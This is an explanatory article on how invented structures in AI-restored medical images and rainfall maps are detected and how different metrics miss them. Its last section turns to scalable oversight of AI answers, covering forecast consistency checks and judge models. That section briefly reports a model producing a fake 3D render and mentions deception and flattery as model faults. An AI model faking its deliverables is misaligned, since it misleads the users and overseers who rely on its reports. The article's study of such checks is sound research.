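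AQuA was 99.8% accurate on about 2,100 kidney images from new patients and 97.8% accurate on about 2,400 lung images. It also rejected all the test images from a staining network trained on only 66 image pairs, which missed many nuclei, a kind of failure absent from AQuA's training. In a harder test, the researchers used ten well-stained slides to adapt AQuA to real stained lung slides from dozens of other laboratories, and it identified badly stained images with 87.6% accuracy.

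Three pathologists who saw the virtual stains without the real ones accepted some of the images that AQuA rejected. In several of these, comparison with the real stain showed missing nuclei. In one lung transplant patient's virtual stain, a poorly trained network left out so many immune cells that a pathologist could have overlooked signs of organ rejection. AQuA also wrongly accepted an image that the pathologists rejected. That image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in AQuA's training data.

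AQuA's headline accuracy measures how well it separates images made by fully trained networks from those made by half-trained ones, which is a narrower task than detecting hallucinations. Every image from a fully trained network is labelled good, even if it contains an invented nucleus. AQuA could therefore score 100% by recognising the general look of images from half-trained networks. The test images also came from only three patients for the kidney and one for the lung.

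*HalluGen* (2025) tests individual hallucinations more directly by inserting them into restored images. Its detector uses only the restored image and the measurement. The paper reports the probability that the detector scores an image with a hallucination higher than one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The probability was 0.91 for false detail that contradicted the measurement, 0.77 for false detail consistent with it, and 0.73 on the outputs of real restoration models.

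## How are invented structures found in medical images?

Microscopists can often image a fixed sample again with a sharper method, but hospitals rarely have a second, complete scan of the patient whose image is in doubt. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies line by line, so scan time depends on the number of lines. A scan of 300 lines at 0.6 seconds each takes three minutes, and recording only every third line reduces that to one. Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *The Current Status of AI-accelerated MRI Techniques in Clinical Use*, list the benefits of faster scans, including more comfort for patients, shorter waiting lists and less blur from movement. Recording the other 200 lines to check the result would give up these benefits. A full scan on another day would show the patient in a different position, and the disease might have changed.

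Skipping lines at regular intervals makes the image fold over, so that distant points land in the same pixel. Scanners separate them with several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue near it. Suppose two points with brightness 10 and 5 overlap. One coil picks up 90% of the first point and 10% of the second, and another picks up 20% and 80%. The readings are 9.5 and 6, and solving the two equations recovers 10 and 5. Now suppose the coils are nearly alike, with one picking up 50% of each point and the other picking up 45% and 55%. The equations still have an exact solution, but an error of 1 in the first coil's reading changes the estimate for the first point by 11.

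In such places the measurement barely constrains the image, and the software that removes the noise determines much of what a radiologist sees. Siemens Healthineers sells a network for this purpose, Deep Resolve Boost. Zeller explains in the manufacturer's guide, *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, that the software forces its output to agree with the raw data. It also tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy with older methods, and Zeller warns that this smooth look can mislead radiologists.

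### What a whole-image score misses

Developers usually test such software on old full scans, from which they delete part of the data. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible brightness with the mean squared error over the whole image:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

An image of 320 × 320 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.03 at every pixel has a PSNR of 30.5 dB. Adding a false lesion of 6 × 6 pixels that is 0.3 too bright lowers the PSNR only to 30.3 dB, because the lesion covers 36 of 102,400 pixels. If the software also smooths away noise, so that the typical error elsewhere falls to 0.02, the PSNR of the image with the false lesion rises to 33.6 dB, about 3 dB higher than that of the noisier image without it.

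Structural similarity (SSIM) has the same weakness. The software computes it in a small window around each pixel and averages the results. With windows of 7 × 7 pixels, only 144 windows touch the false lesion. Even if the score in all of them fell from 0.95 to 0, the average would fall by 0.001.

The 2020 fastMRI challenge was a competition to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the organisers reported false brain structures in some of the entries that used deep learning.

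### Comparing small patches

Kc and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell such software. Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), divides the software's output and a reference image from a full scan into matching patches. For each pair of patches, it computes the FRC, which measures how well two images correlate at each spatial frequency. Microscopists use the FRC to compare two halves of their data. In sFRC, only one of the two images comes from the software under test, so a detail the software invents lowers the correlation instead of raising it.

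For each patch, the tester notes the frequency at which the correlation drops below a fixed level, such as 0.5. A low frequency means that the output differs from the reference even in fairly broad features. The tester flags patches whose frequency falls below a threshold, set just above the highest frequency among patches in which experts have marked hallucinations. If three marked patches drop below 0.5 at 0.22, 0.28 and 0.31 waves per millimetre, the method flags a new patch that drops at 0.25 and passes one that drops at 0.40.

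The threshold has to stay well below the finest scales, where noise makes even two full scans of the same object differ. Kc and colleagues found that patches at least 96 pixels wide diluted small errors, as a whole-image score does, while patches of 32 pixels or less caused more false alarms.

They first tried the method on computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from X-ray measurements. They kept every fourth pixel of CT images in each direction and trained a GAN on images from six patients to restore the rest. They then set the threshold using five images from a seventh patient. An FDA medical officer pointed out plaque-like spots that the GAN had added, and the team also marked false indentations and distorted shapes. The threshold was 0.33 waves per millimetre, so a patch had to agree with the reference down to waves about 3 mm long.

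The team then ran the method on 188 images of the same patient. It found kinds of error that nobody had marked when setting the threshold, including a single loop of bowel that the GAN had drawn as two. In another patch, the GAN had made fat as dark as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this error could affect a diagnosis. The method missed several false structures in one image but flagged the same regions in nearby slices.

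CT scanners can produce a smooth or a sharp image from the same measurements. The GAN had been trained on smooth images, so the team used sharp ones to test it on unfamiliar data. They also tested a newer GAN and plain interpolation.

| | Smooth images, PSNR | Smooth images, patches flagged | Sharp images, PSNR | Sharp images, patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 33.9 dB | 36.8% | 32.9 dB | 39.0% |
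| First GAN | 36.7 dB | 3.7% | 33.7 dB | 6.5% |
| Newer GAN | 39.9 dB | 4.2% | 36.1 dB | 7.5% |

The share of flagged patches rose by about three percentage points for both GANs on the sharp images. Kc and colleagues attribute the rise to the unfamiliar data. But the share also rose by two points for interpolation, which is not trained on any data. Part of the increase may therefore come from the sharp references, which contain more fine detail and noise that the outputs can fail to match.

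The newer GAN had a much better PSNR than the first, but the method flagged slightly more of its patches. The newer GAN may have hallucinated more, or the method may have raised more false alarms. The researchers leave both explanations open.

### MRI without expert markings

For MRI, Kc and colleagues based the threshold on imaging theory instead of expert markings. They took five of the children's brain scans that Bhadra and colleagues had used to test a network trained on adults, and gave the same network a third of the data. On one scan, they adjusted the settings until the flagged patches overlapped with Bhadra and colleagues' hallucination maps. They then applied those settings to the other four scans, which contained 196 patches. In the table, direct reconstruction is a method that fills in nothing, and total variation is a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes.

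| | Data used | PSNR | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reconstruction | nearly all | 30.5 dB | 2 |
| Direct reconstruction | half | 29.2 dB | 22 |
| Direct reconstruction | a third | 27.7 dB | 60 |
| Trained network | a third | 28.2 dB | 43 |
| Total variation | a third | 28.1 dB | 42 |

With a third of the data, the network removed less than a third of the disagreements found in direct reconstruction, and it did no better than the classical method. Its images still looked cleaner than the direct reconstruction. In this table, PSNR ranks the five reconstructions in almost the same order as sFRC does, although Kc and colleagues cite PSNR as a misleading guide to hallucinations. sFRC has a clearer advantage in showing a reviewer where to look.

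The medical officer and the team reviewed the flagged patches and found an anomaly in nearly all of them, such as thickened grey matter or a missing fold. In the images from nearly complete data, where there was almost nothing to invent, only two patches were flagged. Both results suggest few false alarms. But reviewing only flagged patches can't show how many errors the method missed. In one region, both sFRC and the theoretical maps missed a false narrowing of the white matter. Calculating overall detection and false-alarm rates would require experts to label the unflagged patches too, which Kc and colleagues leave to future work.

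The reported "hallucination rate" is therefore the share of patches that disagree with the reference for any reason. With the CT threshold, the method flagged most patches in images with ordinary blur, noise or distortion. Interpolation mostly loses detail and adds little, so its 37% rate may reflect lost detail more than invented structure.

The result also depends on the threshold. In another test, a recent CT method reconstructed an image from only 36 X-ray views. With a threshold of 0.33 waves per millimetre, sFRC flagged nothing, because the two reconstructions matched for features down to 3 mm and the test did not check for finer errors. With a threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer confirmed changes to the bowel wall and a lost boundary between muscles.

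Every version of sFRC needs a reference from a full scan of the same patient. Developers can therefore use it to test software before hospitals adopt it, but it cannot rule out invented structures in a new patient's image. Even if the software is known to alter 4% of patches in earlier scans, a radiologist doesn't know which patches it altered in a new scan, or whether the new patient resembles the earlier ones.

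### When the test data are already processed

In 2022, Efrat Shimron and colleagues drew attention to another problem with testing on old scans. Public collections often contain finished images instead of raw measurements. Testers can apply a Fourier transform to a finished image, delete some frequencies and treat the rest as an accelerated scan. But earlier processing may have made the deleted frequencies easy to recover, so the scores are too high.

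Scanners often enlarge an image by surrounding the recorded frequencies with zeros. Suppose a scanner records 200 lines and its software adds 200 lines of zeros. A tester later keeps 100 of the 400 lines, taking 80 from the recorded part because the central frequencies matter most. The tester reports fourfold acceleration, but the network receives 80 of the 200 real lines, an acceleration of only 2.5. The network had nothing to recover in 180 of the 300 deleted lines because they contained only zeros.

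Finished images also usually keep only the brightness at each point and discard the signal's phase. The Fourier transform of such an image is symmetric, so each line has a counterpart on the opposite side with the same information. If the tester deletes a line but keeps its counterpart, no information is lost. In a real scan, the phase varies across the body, so the two lines contain different information.

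The MRI test of sFRC has this weakness, since its scans were brightness-only images to which Bhadra and colleagues had added artificial noise. The simulation also used a single coil, which makes the problem harder than it is on most clinical scanners. The flagged shares are therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a hospital, and they could be too high or too low. Kc and colleagues argue that the software made errors even though they kept their tasks simple.

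In *Global-Token U-Net with Hybrid Loss for Trustworthy Medical Image Super-Resolution*, Shang, Xu and Wang (2026) used only finished images. They shrank 800 photographs of the retina from 2,048 to 256 pixels across and trained a network to restore them. To measure trustworthiness, they shrank the output again and compared it with the input. A false blood vessel can pass this data-consistency check. They also made the training and test inputs with the same shrinking rule, so high scores don't show how the network would handle the blur of a real low-resolution camera.

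Developers can avoid the problem by starting from raw measurements or by scanning the same person in both modes, as the stroke MRI team did with a volunteer.

### What radiologists' ratings measure

Hospitals mostly rely on studies where radiologists look at the images. Haller and colleagues asked the makers of certified MRI acceleration software for published studies of their products and received 93. Of these, 94% assessed visual image quality, but only 29% clearly examined how well the images showed small lesions. Since the companies supplied the list, it may leave out unfavourable studies.

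Quality ratings are weak evidence that the structures in an image are real. In *Evaluation of deep-learning TSE images in clinical musculoskeletal imaging*, radiologists preferred the deep-learning image in 124 of 232 cases and had no preference in 65. The paper concludes that the software shortens scans with "no loss in diagnostic accuracy". Preferences can't establish that, because a radiologist may well prefer a clean image of a false lesion to a noisy image of healthy tissue.

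*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of invented structures with Deep Resolve Boost. A 30-year-old man with hip pain had a conventional scan that took 3 minutes 3 seconds and, in the same session, an accelerated scan that took a minute less. The accelerated images showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and further damage on the head of the femur, but the conventional images showed an intact joint.

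The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive slices. Radiologists often check a doubtful spot by looking for it in neighbouring slices, and here that check would have made the finding more convincing.

Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional scan as the ground truth, but the two scans differed in more than the software. The accelerated scan had pixels about a quarter the size and measured each line once instead of averaging two measurements, so the network had much more noise to remove. A finer scan can also show real damage that a coarser one misses, and they report no surgery that would have ruled this out. Reconstructing the same accelerated data without the network would have helped to show whether the network produced the apparent damage. Because the case involves only one patient, it shows that errors of this kind can occur but not how often.

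Haller and colleagues think hallucinations are probably rare at the acceleration manufacturers recommend, typically twofold to fourfold, but say they have been poorly investigated. Small studies can easily miss a rare error. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists assessed accelerated and conventional scans of 26 patients without knowing which was which. If software invented a lesion in one patient in 50, a study of that size would have a 59% chance of including no such case.

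### Tests of a particular diagnosis

In a stricter reader study, radiologists make diagnoses, and researchers compare them with an independent reference. For knees, that reference can be arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks into the joint with a small camera. *Deep learning superresolution for simultaneous multislice* used arthroscopy to check fourfold acceleration, and *Clinical implementation of sixfold accelerated deep learning* used it to check sixfold. Each study had seven radiologists.

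Arthroscopy doesn't depend on the scanner's noise or the network's training data, so it can expose an error that two MRI scans share. But surgeons operate mainly on people who probably have something wrong. The sixfold study included only patients who had undergone surgery, so it could test few healthy knees, where an invented tear would do the most harm.

Researchers call this kind of evaluation task-based because it measures how well someone can do a specific job with the images. In a forced-choice test, the reader sees two images and has to pick the one that contains a lesion. Guessing is correct 50% of the time. In a multireader, multicase study, several radiologists diagnose the same set of patients, which lets researchers separate the effect of the software from differences between radiologists.

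Testing readers on a diagnostic task can reveal harm that quality ratings don't show. Haller and colleagues describe a study of 33 patients in which readers missed five of 94 brain metastases on accelerated images and were more likely to miss those smaller than 4 mm. Missing a small metastasis may not matter in a patient with many, but it could change the treatment of a patient with no others.

A computer program can also take the reader's place. The simplest one multiplies the image by the expected pattern of the lesion, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. Suppose the lesion should brighten the middle two of four pixels, so the pattern is (0, 1, 1, 0). An image of (0, 2, 2, 0) scores 4, and an empty image scores 0. If the software erases the lesion, the score falls and the test detects the loss. But an image of (5, 0, 0, 0), with a bright false spot at the edge, also scores 0, so the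 test misses the false spot.

Human readers notice more than this program does, but studies that use them have a similar limit, because the researchers decide in advance which findings to count. A study of liver lesions doesn't measure whether the software has split a loop of bowel in two. Kc and colleagues make this point about task-based tests in general, since hallucinations vary and are hard to predict.

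Researchers can at least choose tasks where errors are likely and harmful. For example, *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* examined how faster scans affect the perception of remaining tumour in 33 patients scanned within 48 hours of surgery. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that too much smoothing can imitate the smudged dark area that radiologists associate with prostate cancer. It can also erase subtle signs near the edge of the gland. A test of prostate software therefore needs both patients without cancer and patients with small tumours near the edge to detect both errors.

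## Which check catches which error?

Real outputs often contain several errors at once, so it is hard to tell which one a score responds to. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (Skok and Pic, 2026) addresses this with 31 artificial situations for testing forecast scores, where the tester knows exactly which error is present and how large it is. In an even simpler model, with one unseen number at each point of a map, every check has an exact answer.

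### Four ways to fill in the detail

Let the unseen detail at each point be d = a + b. The input determines a but contains no information about b. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so d has variance 1. All of d lies in the null space, like the d in the rainfall example, where the two halves receive 10 + d and 10 − d.

Four generators fill in the detail differently:

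- A returns a plus fresh noise with a variance of 0.5 in each sample.
- B returns random detail with a variance of 1, unrelated to the input.
- C returns a alone.
- D returns a plus a false pattern that has a variance of 0.5 across the map and is the same in every sample.

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5, so the true rainfall is (10.5, 9.5). C always returns (11, 9). If the false pattern is 0.6 at this point, D always returns (11.6, 8.4). A and B return a different pair each time. Every output averages 10, so all four generators pass the data-consistency check.

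| | Variance | Squared error, one sample | Squared error, ensemble average | Rank histogram | CRPS, large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right noise | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | flat | 0.399 |
| B: unrelated detail | 1 | 2 | 1 | flat | 0.564 |
| C: predictable part only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | U-shaped | 0.564 |
| D: fixed false pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | U-shaped | 0.798 |

The squared error of one sample is the variance of the output minus the truth, and the variances of independent parts add. For A, the difference is its noise minus b, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For D, it is the false pattern minus b, which also gives 1. For B, it is the difference between two unrelated details, each with a variance of 1, which gives 2. For C, only b remains, which gives 0.5. Averaging many samples removes the noise from A and leaves a. It reduces B to zero everywhere, so the error is the whole of d. It doesn't change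 C or D.

In A, the truth and the samples each equal *a* plus independent noise of the same size, so the truth is equally likely to have any rank and the histogram is flat. In B, they are all independent draws with a variance of 1, so the histogram is also flat. The samples from C are identical to each other, as are those from D, so the truth lies either above or below all of them and the histogram has the most extreme U shape possible.

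For bell curves, the CRPS formula given earlier depends only on the squared error of one sample and the spread (standard deviation) s among the samples:

CRPS = 0.798 × √(squared error of one sample) − 0.564 × s

The spread is 0.707 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The scores are therefore 0.798 − 0.399 = 0.399 for A, 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564 for B, 0.798 × 0.707 = 0.564 for C, and 0.798 for D.

### Right texture, no information

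B has the right variance and a flat rank histogram, so it passes the spectrum and calibration checks even though it contains no information about the true detail. With real maps, its noise would also need the right spatial pattern to pass. B's squared error is 2, twice that of a map with no detail. ECMWF's *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* describes this double penalty for a misplaced shower.

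A tester can detect B's error without a reference by averaging many samples for each input. A's average changes with the input, but B's is always zero. A changing average shows that the generator uses the input, but not that it uses it correctly. With a reference, the tester can also split the cases by a simple prediction such as C's. Where a is positive, the truth falls in the upper half of B's samples 75% of the time, even though the histogram for all cases combined is flat.

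B and C have the same CRPS, although C contains everything predictable about the detail. C is more useful for a warning about tonight, but B is more useful to an engineer, who would get too few extremes from C because it has only half the true variance. C is easy to repair. Its past errors are draws of b, so adding randomly chosen past errors to C turns it into A and lowers the CRPS to 0.399. Adding noise to B doesn't give it any information about the detail.

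These scores also don't measure texture, because they are computed separately at each point. Skok and Pic generate smooth and jagged ensembles with the same probabilities at every point, and a point-by-point CRPS cannot distinguish them.

### The best squared error

C has the lowest squared error because it leaves out everything unpredictable. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives the squared error of an output as σ² + 1 − 2σρ, where σ is the output's standard deviation and ρ is its correlation with a truth of variance 1. For a given correlation, the error is smallest when σ = ρ, so minimizing squared error makes partly predictable detail weaker than it is in the truth. For C, both σ and ρ are 0.707.

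Retraining GraphCast, the AI forecasting model, with a modified error that penalises wrong amplitude and poor placement separately improved the finest scale it resolved properly from 1,250 km to 160 km. In the small model, the best single answer under this modified error is √2 × a. This is the rescaled guess from the discussion of realism and fidelity, with the right variance and a squared error of 0.59. It would pass the spectrum check despite having no spread, so a sharp map can be a blurred one with its contrast increased. Its CRPS would be 0.61, slightly worse than C's.

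*Evaluating Cross-region Generalization for Wavelet-Diffusion Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) reports the same conflict between scores for two versions of a real rainfall model. One version had the lower squared error, while the other came closer to the true spectrum and distribution of intensities.

But squared error can also favour false detail over blur. *HalluGen* reports that peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on squared error, ranked images with hallucinations above slightly blurred but correct ones. This can happen when the false detail is local. C's squared error would rise from 0.5 to 0.505 if it added D's false pattern to only 1% of the map, but to 0.52 if it instead weakened *a* by a fifth everywhere.

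### Repeatable and wrong

A and D have the same variance and the same squared error for one sample, so neither measure distinguishes noise that reflects real uncertainty from a fixed false pattern. Comparing two samples from each reveals the difference, but it can make D look more reliable, because its samples agree perfectly while those from A have a correlation of only 0.5. Yet a sample from either has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. In a calibrated ensemble, the samples should agree with each other only as well as they agree with the truth.

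If D's pattern is the same every day, a tester with a reference can find it by averaging the errors at each point. After 100 days, the average shows the pattern to within about 0.07, compared with a typical size of 0.71. Averaging would not reveal a pattern that changes with the input.

A developer might try to fix D by adding noise until the spread matches the error. The average of D's samples has a squared error of 1, so the noise needs a variance of 1, which raises the total variance to 2 and makes D fail the spectrum check. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) makes the same point for a similar model, that if all samples share an error, their spread can match their error only if their total variance is wrong.

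That rule assumes the samples contain the predictable part at full strength. A generator can violate this assumption by returning half of a, a shared false pattern with a variance of 0.125 that changes from day to day, and fresh noise with a variance of 0.75. The total variance is 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.75 = 1. The average of its samples misses half of a and all of b and includes the false pattern, so its squared error is 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.75, which equals the variance of the noise. The generator therefore passes both the spectrum and calibration checks, even though every sample for a given day contains the same false pattern. Its CRPS is 0.489, but a tester would need a better model for comparison to know that this is poor.

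Even A can fail when conditions change, and no test on present-day data would reveal the failure. Suppose that in a warmer climate, the same input comes with twice as much predictable detail, so the truth becomes 2a + b. The squared error of A's ensemble average doubles to 1, but the variance of its samples around that average stays at 0.5. A is now overconfident, and its outputs have a variance of 1, while the truth has a variance of 2.5.

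### A generator that copies its sensors

A fifth generator, E, returns the exact detail at every sensor that guides it and B's random detail everywhere else. Its squared error is 0 at the guiding sensors and 2 at the withheld ones.

If a tester pooled the 8,294 guiding and 1,778 withheld stations in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, E would have an average squared error of 0.35 and a CRPS of 0.10. Both are better than A's scores, although E has no information about any place without a guiding station. Scoring only the withheld stations gives E an average squared error of 2 and a CRPS of 0.564, the same as B's.

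A slightly more sophisticated version of E could also do well at withheld sensors by using nearby readings. If the detail at two places has a correlation of 0.9, multiplying one reading by 0.9 predicts the other with a squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. At a correlation of 0.1, the error is 0.99. A tester therefore needs to withhold sensors that are far from any guiding sensor, or report the error by distance from the nearest guiding sensor.

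### The checks side by side

In *Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot*, Elberkennou, Demler and colleagues (2026) planted five errors in real weather fields. The spectrum detected blur, added noise and a checkerboard pattern, but missed two kinds of splice, one that broke links between distant regions and one that broke links between variables. A comparison of global averages detected both splices but missed the other three errors. None of the four standard measures they tried detected all five.

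Neural networks trained to tell real fields from altered ones detected all five errors, but each network was trained on examples of the one error it had to detect. The method also compares collections of maps, not each map with that day's weather, so even a perfect version would find nothing wrong with B, whose outputs have exactly the same distribution as the truth.

In the table below, misplaced detail means B's error, and shared bias means a false pattern common to all samples, as in D.

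| Check | Blur | Misplaced detail | Overconfidence | Shared bias | Failure under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data consistency | No | Only if it changes the coarse values | No | Only if it changes the coarse values | Only if it changes the coarse values |
| Power spectrum | Yes | No | No | Only if it changes the texture | Only with a target for those conditions |
| Rank histogram, spread against error | Only missing spread | No | Yes | Yes, unless the reference shares it | Only with a reference for those conditions |
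| CRPS | Only missing spread | Yes, beside a better model | Yes, beside a better model | Yes, beside a better model | Only with a reference for those conditions |
| Agreement between samples or halves of the data | No | Yes, if it is random | No | No | No |
| Withheld sensors | Hardly | Yes, near the sensors | Yes, with several samples | Yes, if their errors are independent | Yes, with whole regions or years withheld |
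| Perfect-model test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the simulator's own | Yes, as far as the simulator is right |
| Second physical measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes, over many cases | Yes, unless both methods share it | Only for the cases measured |

### An order for testing

It makes sense to begin with quick checks that can reject a model, because passing them proves little. The order of the remaining checks depends on what the output is for.

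For a climate map, the tester can first check every output against its coarse input and look for impossible values such as negative rain. Next, the tester can compare spectra and histograms with the reference, which reveals blur. The model should then score better on CRPS than two simple baselines: random maps from an archive, which resemble B, and a regression network with its own past errors added, which resembles A. If the model can't beat the second baseline, the tester has no reason to prefer it to the regression network. If it can, the tester can check calibration separately for different kinds of weather. *RainAtlas* also scores rainfall maps after averaging them over 4, 8 and 12 grid cells, which helps distinguish small position errors from large ones.

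The next step is to test against sensors, with whole regions and years withheld. *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) withheld a fifth of the stations and the final year, and in another test trained a network without any Swiss stations. That network still received readings from 80% of the Swiss stations when it made predictions, so the test doesn't show how it would perform in a region without stations. The last step is a perfect-model test in a warmer climate, scored on the change in extremes as well as the amounts. It comes last because it needs long simulations, but a team that plans to publish projections can't skip it.

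For a scan, placement matters more than texture, so checks of spectra and long-run statistics are less urgent. Before training a network, a developer can paste small lesions into full scans and check which ones the shortened measurement would miss. If it would miss a lesion that doctors need to see, the scan must record more data, because a better network can't recover the missing information. The developer can then test the network on raw data from full scans and score the results patch by patch. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) found that 60 of 84 studies with pixel-based scores reported no other measure. Only 6.8% of the studies it reviewed compared such scores with readers' judgements of the same data.

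A reader study should follow, in which readers make a diagnosis that is compared with an independent reference. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) warns that realistic hallucinations can mislead even experts, and that it is hard to decide how many cases they need to review. As a rough guide, if no invented lesions are found in 300 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Once the software is in use, the data-consistency check can run on every scan, and a radiologist with doubts can ask for a less processed image. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) gives the example of switching off a smoothing option that may have hidden a lesion.

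For a cell image, a microscopist can start by giving the network pure noise and by blurring its outputs again with a separately measured blur. Splitting the raw data before any processing then shows which details are reproducible, but D would pass this test perfectly. The next test uses objects of known shape, in several sizes the developers haven't seen. If the network passes, the microscopist can fix a few cells of the same type and image the same structure with a sharper method, ideally one that doesn't rely on the same dye. Drawing many samples for the living cell is worthwhile only after that. If 30 of 100 samples show two filaments and the rest show one, the image doesn't settle how many there are. If all 100 show two, the microscopist still needs the fixed cells to judge whether the network resembles A or D.

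## Do these checks work on AI answers that people cannot verify?

A microscopist who doubts a sharpened image can preserve a few similar cells and measure them by a better method. But someone who asks an AI system for a ten-year forecast, a research plan or a long calculation may have nothing better to compare the answer with. Researchers call the problem of judging such answers scalable oversight.

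Oversight is much easier where a good measurement exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that look for ways to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models. Public benchmarks measured whether a fix worked, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The paper contrasts this with tasks that only people can judge, where flawed judgement may let an agent's errors pass unnoticed.

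People may be unable to verify an answer because information is missing, as with next year's election or the rain in each half of a coarse grid square. They may also lack the skill or time to check an answer that the question already determines, as in a long calculation. Because no information is missing from a calculation, it allows a kind of check that has no counterpart in imaging.

| Check on images and maps | Counterpart for AI answers | What can still pass |
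|---|---|---|
| Data consistency | Related answers don't contradict each other | Wrong answers that fit together |
| Realistic power spectrum | A judge thinks the work looks sound | Convincing work that is wrong |
| Ensemble calibration | Stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | Faults that cancel out in the average |
| Perfect-model test | Tests on questions with known answers, or with planted errors | Errors unlike those in the test |
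| Second physical measurement | A separate solution to the same problem | An error that both solutions share |
| None | A program checks every step of a proof | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

The researchers who developed these tests compare them with betting markets and laboratory instruments. The parallels with scans and rainfall maps are not theirs.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

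Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a certain candidate will become president and a 70% chance that someone else will. The second forecast implies a 30% chance for the candidate, which contradicts the first. Whatever the true chance is, at least one forecast must be off by 10 percentage points or more, and a tester can know this years before the election. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain an approach that Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023.

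The argument uses the same triangle inequality that gave the minimum error for the coarse rainfall map, except that here a single truth must be far from at least one of two outputs.

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They treat the forecasts as market prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. In the example, the trader moves the two prices from 50% and 70% to about 39.6% and 60.4%. If the candidate wins, the trader loses 23 cents on the first price and gains 28 on the second. If someone else wins, the trader gains 19 cents on the first and loses 15 on the second. The profit is about 4 cents either way.

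A model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next, so the test needs some tolerance, just as the data-consistency check allows for noise. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite are just over this limit.

They use ten such rules. One concerns conditional probabilities. If the chance of a drought is 40% and the chance of a price rise in a drought is 50%, the chance of both together must be 20%. They ask the model each question separately so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

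The models included GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the questions were about 2024 events that happened after the models' training data ended. Models with fewer contradictions also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between contradictions and forecast errors was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

This correlation is good evidence that the check can help rank forecasters, at least among models of that period, but much weaker evidence about any single forecast. A more capable model is likely to be better at both logic and prediction, which would produce the correlation even if removing a contradiction did nothing for accuracy. And a forecaster that gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in a desert never contradicts itself, but it greatly overestimates the chance of rain.

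Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they no longer contradict each other. The adjusted forecasts satisfied the rules the procedure targeted, but they did no better on other rules and were no more accurate. In the election example, the adjustment would give the candidate about a 40% chance, although the true chance might be 90%. Downscaling models that force their output to match the coarse input have the same limitation.

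The researchers suggest that the link with accuracy may also hold for more capable models and more distant events. They have published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve by 2028, so others can measure contradictions now and compare them with the forecast errors once the outcomes are known.

### Work that looks sound

A realistic power spectrum shows that a map has the texture of weather. Similarly, a judge's approval shows that a piece of written work looks like good work. The judge can be an AI model, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* warns that such a judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. In one example, GPT-5.5 produced a fake 3D render. Detecting it required opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which a judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software.

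*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge ideas for research on AI safety. A model wrote proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% afterwards, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. The study then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

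The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. Almost all the other models were also within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents.

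Part of the gap between 60% and a perfect score comes from errors in the labels. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 77% when p is about 87%. A perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels, and a score of 60% would mean the judge was right about 64% of the time. Noise in rain gauge measurements similarly lowers a good ensemble's score.

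The labels record what researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the projects to see which worked. If the researchers' errors are not independent, their agreement could be misleading. A whole field can favour a fashionable approach that later fails, and a model that correctly preferred something else would lose points.

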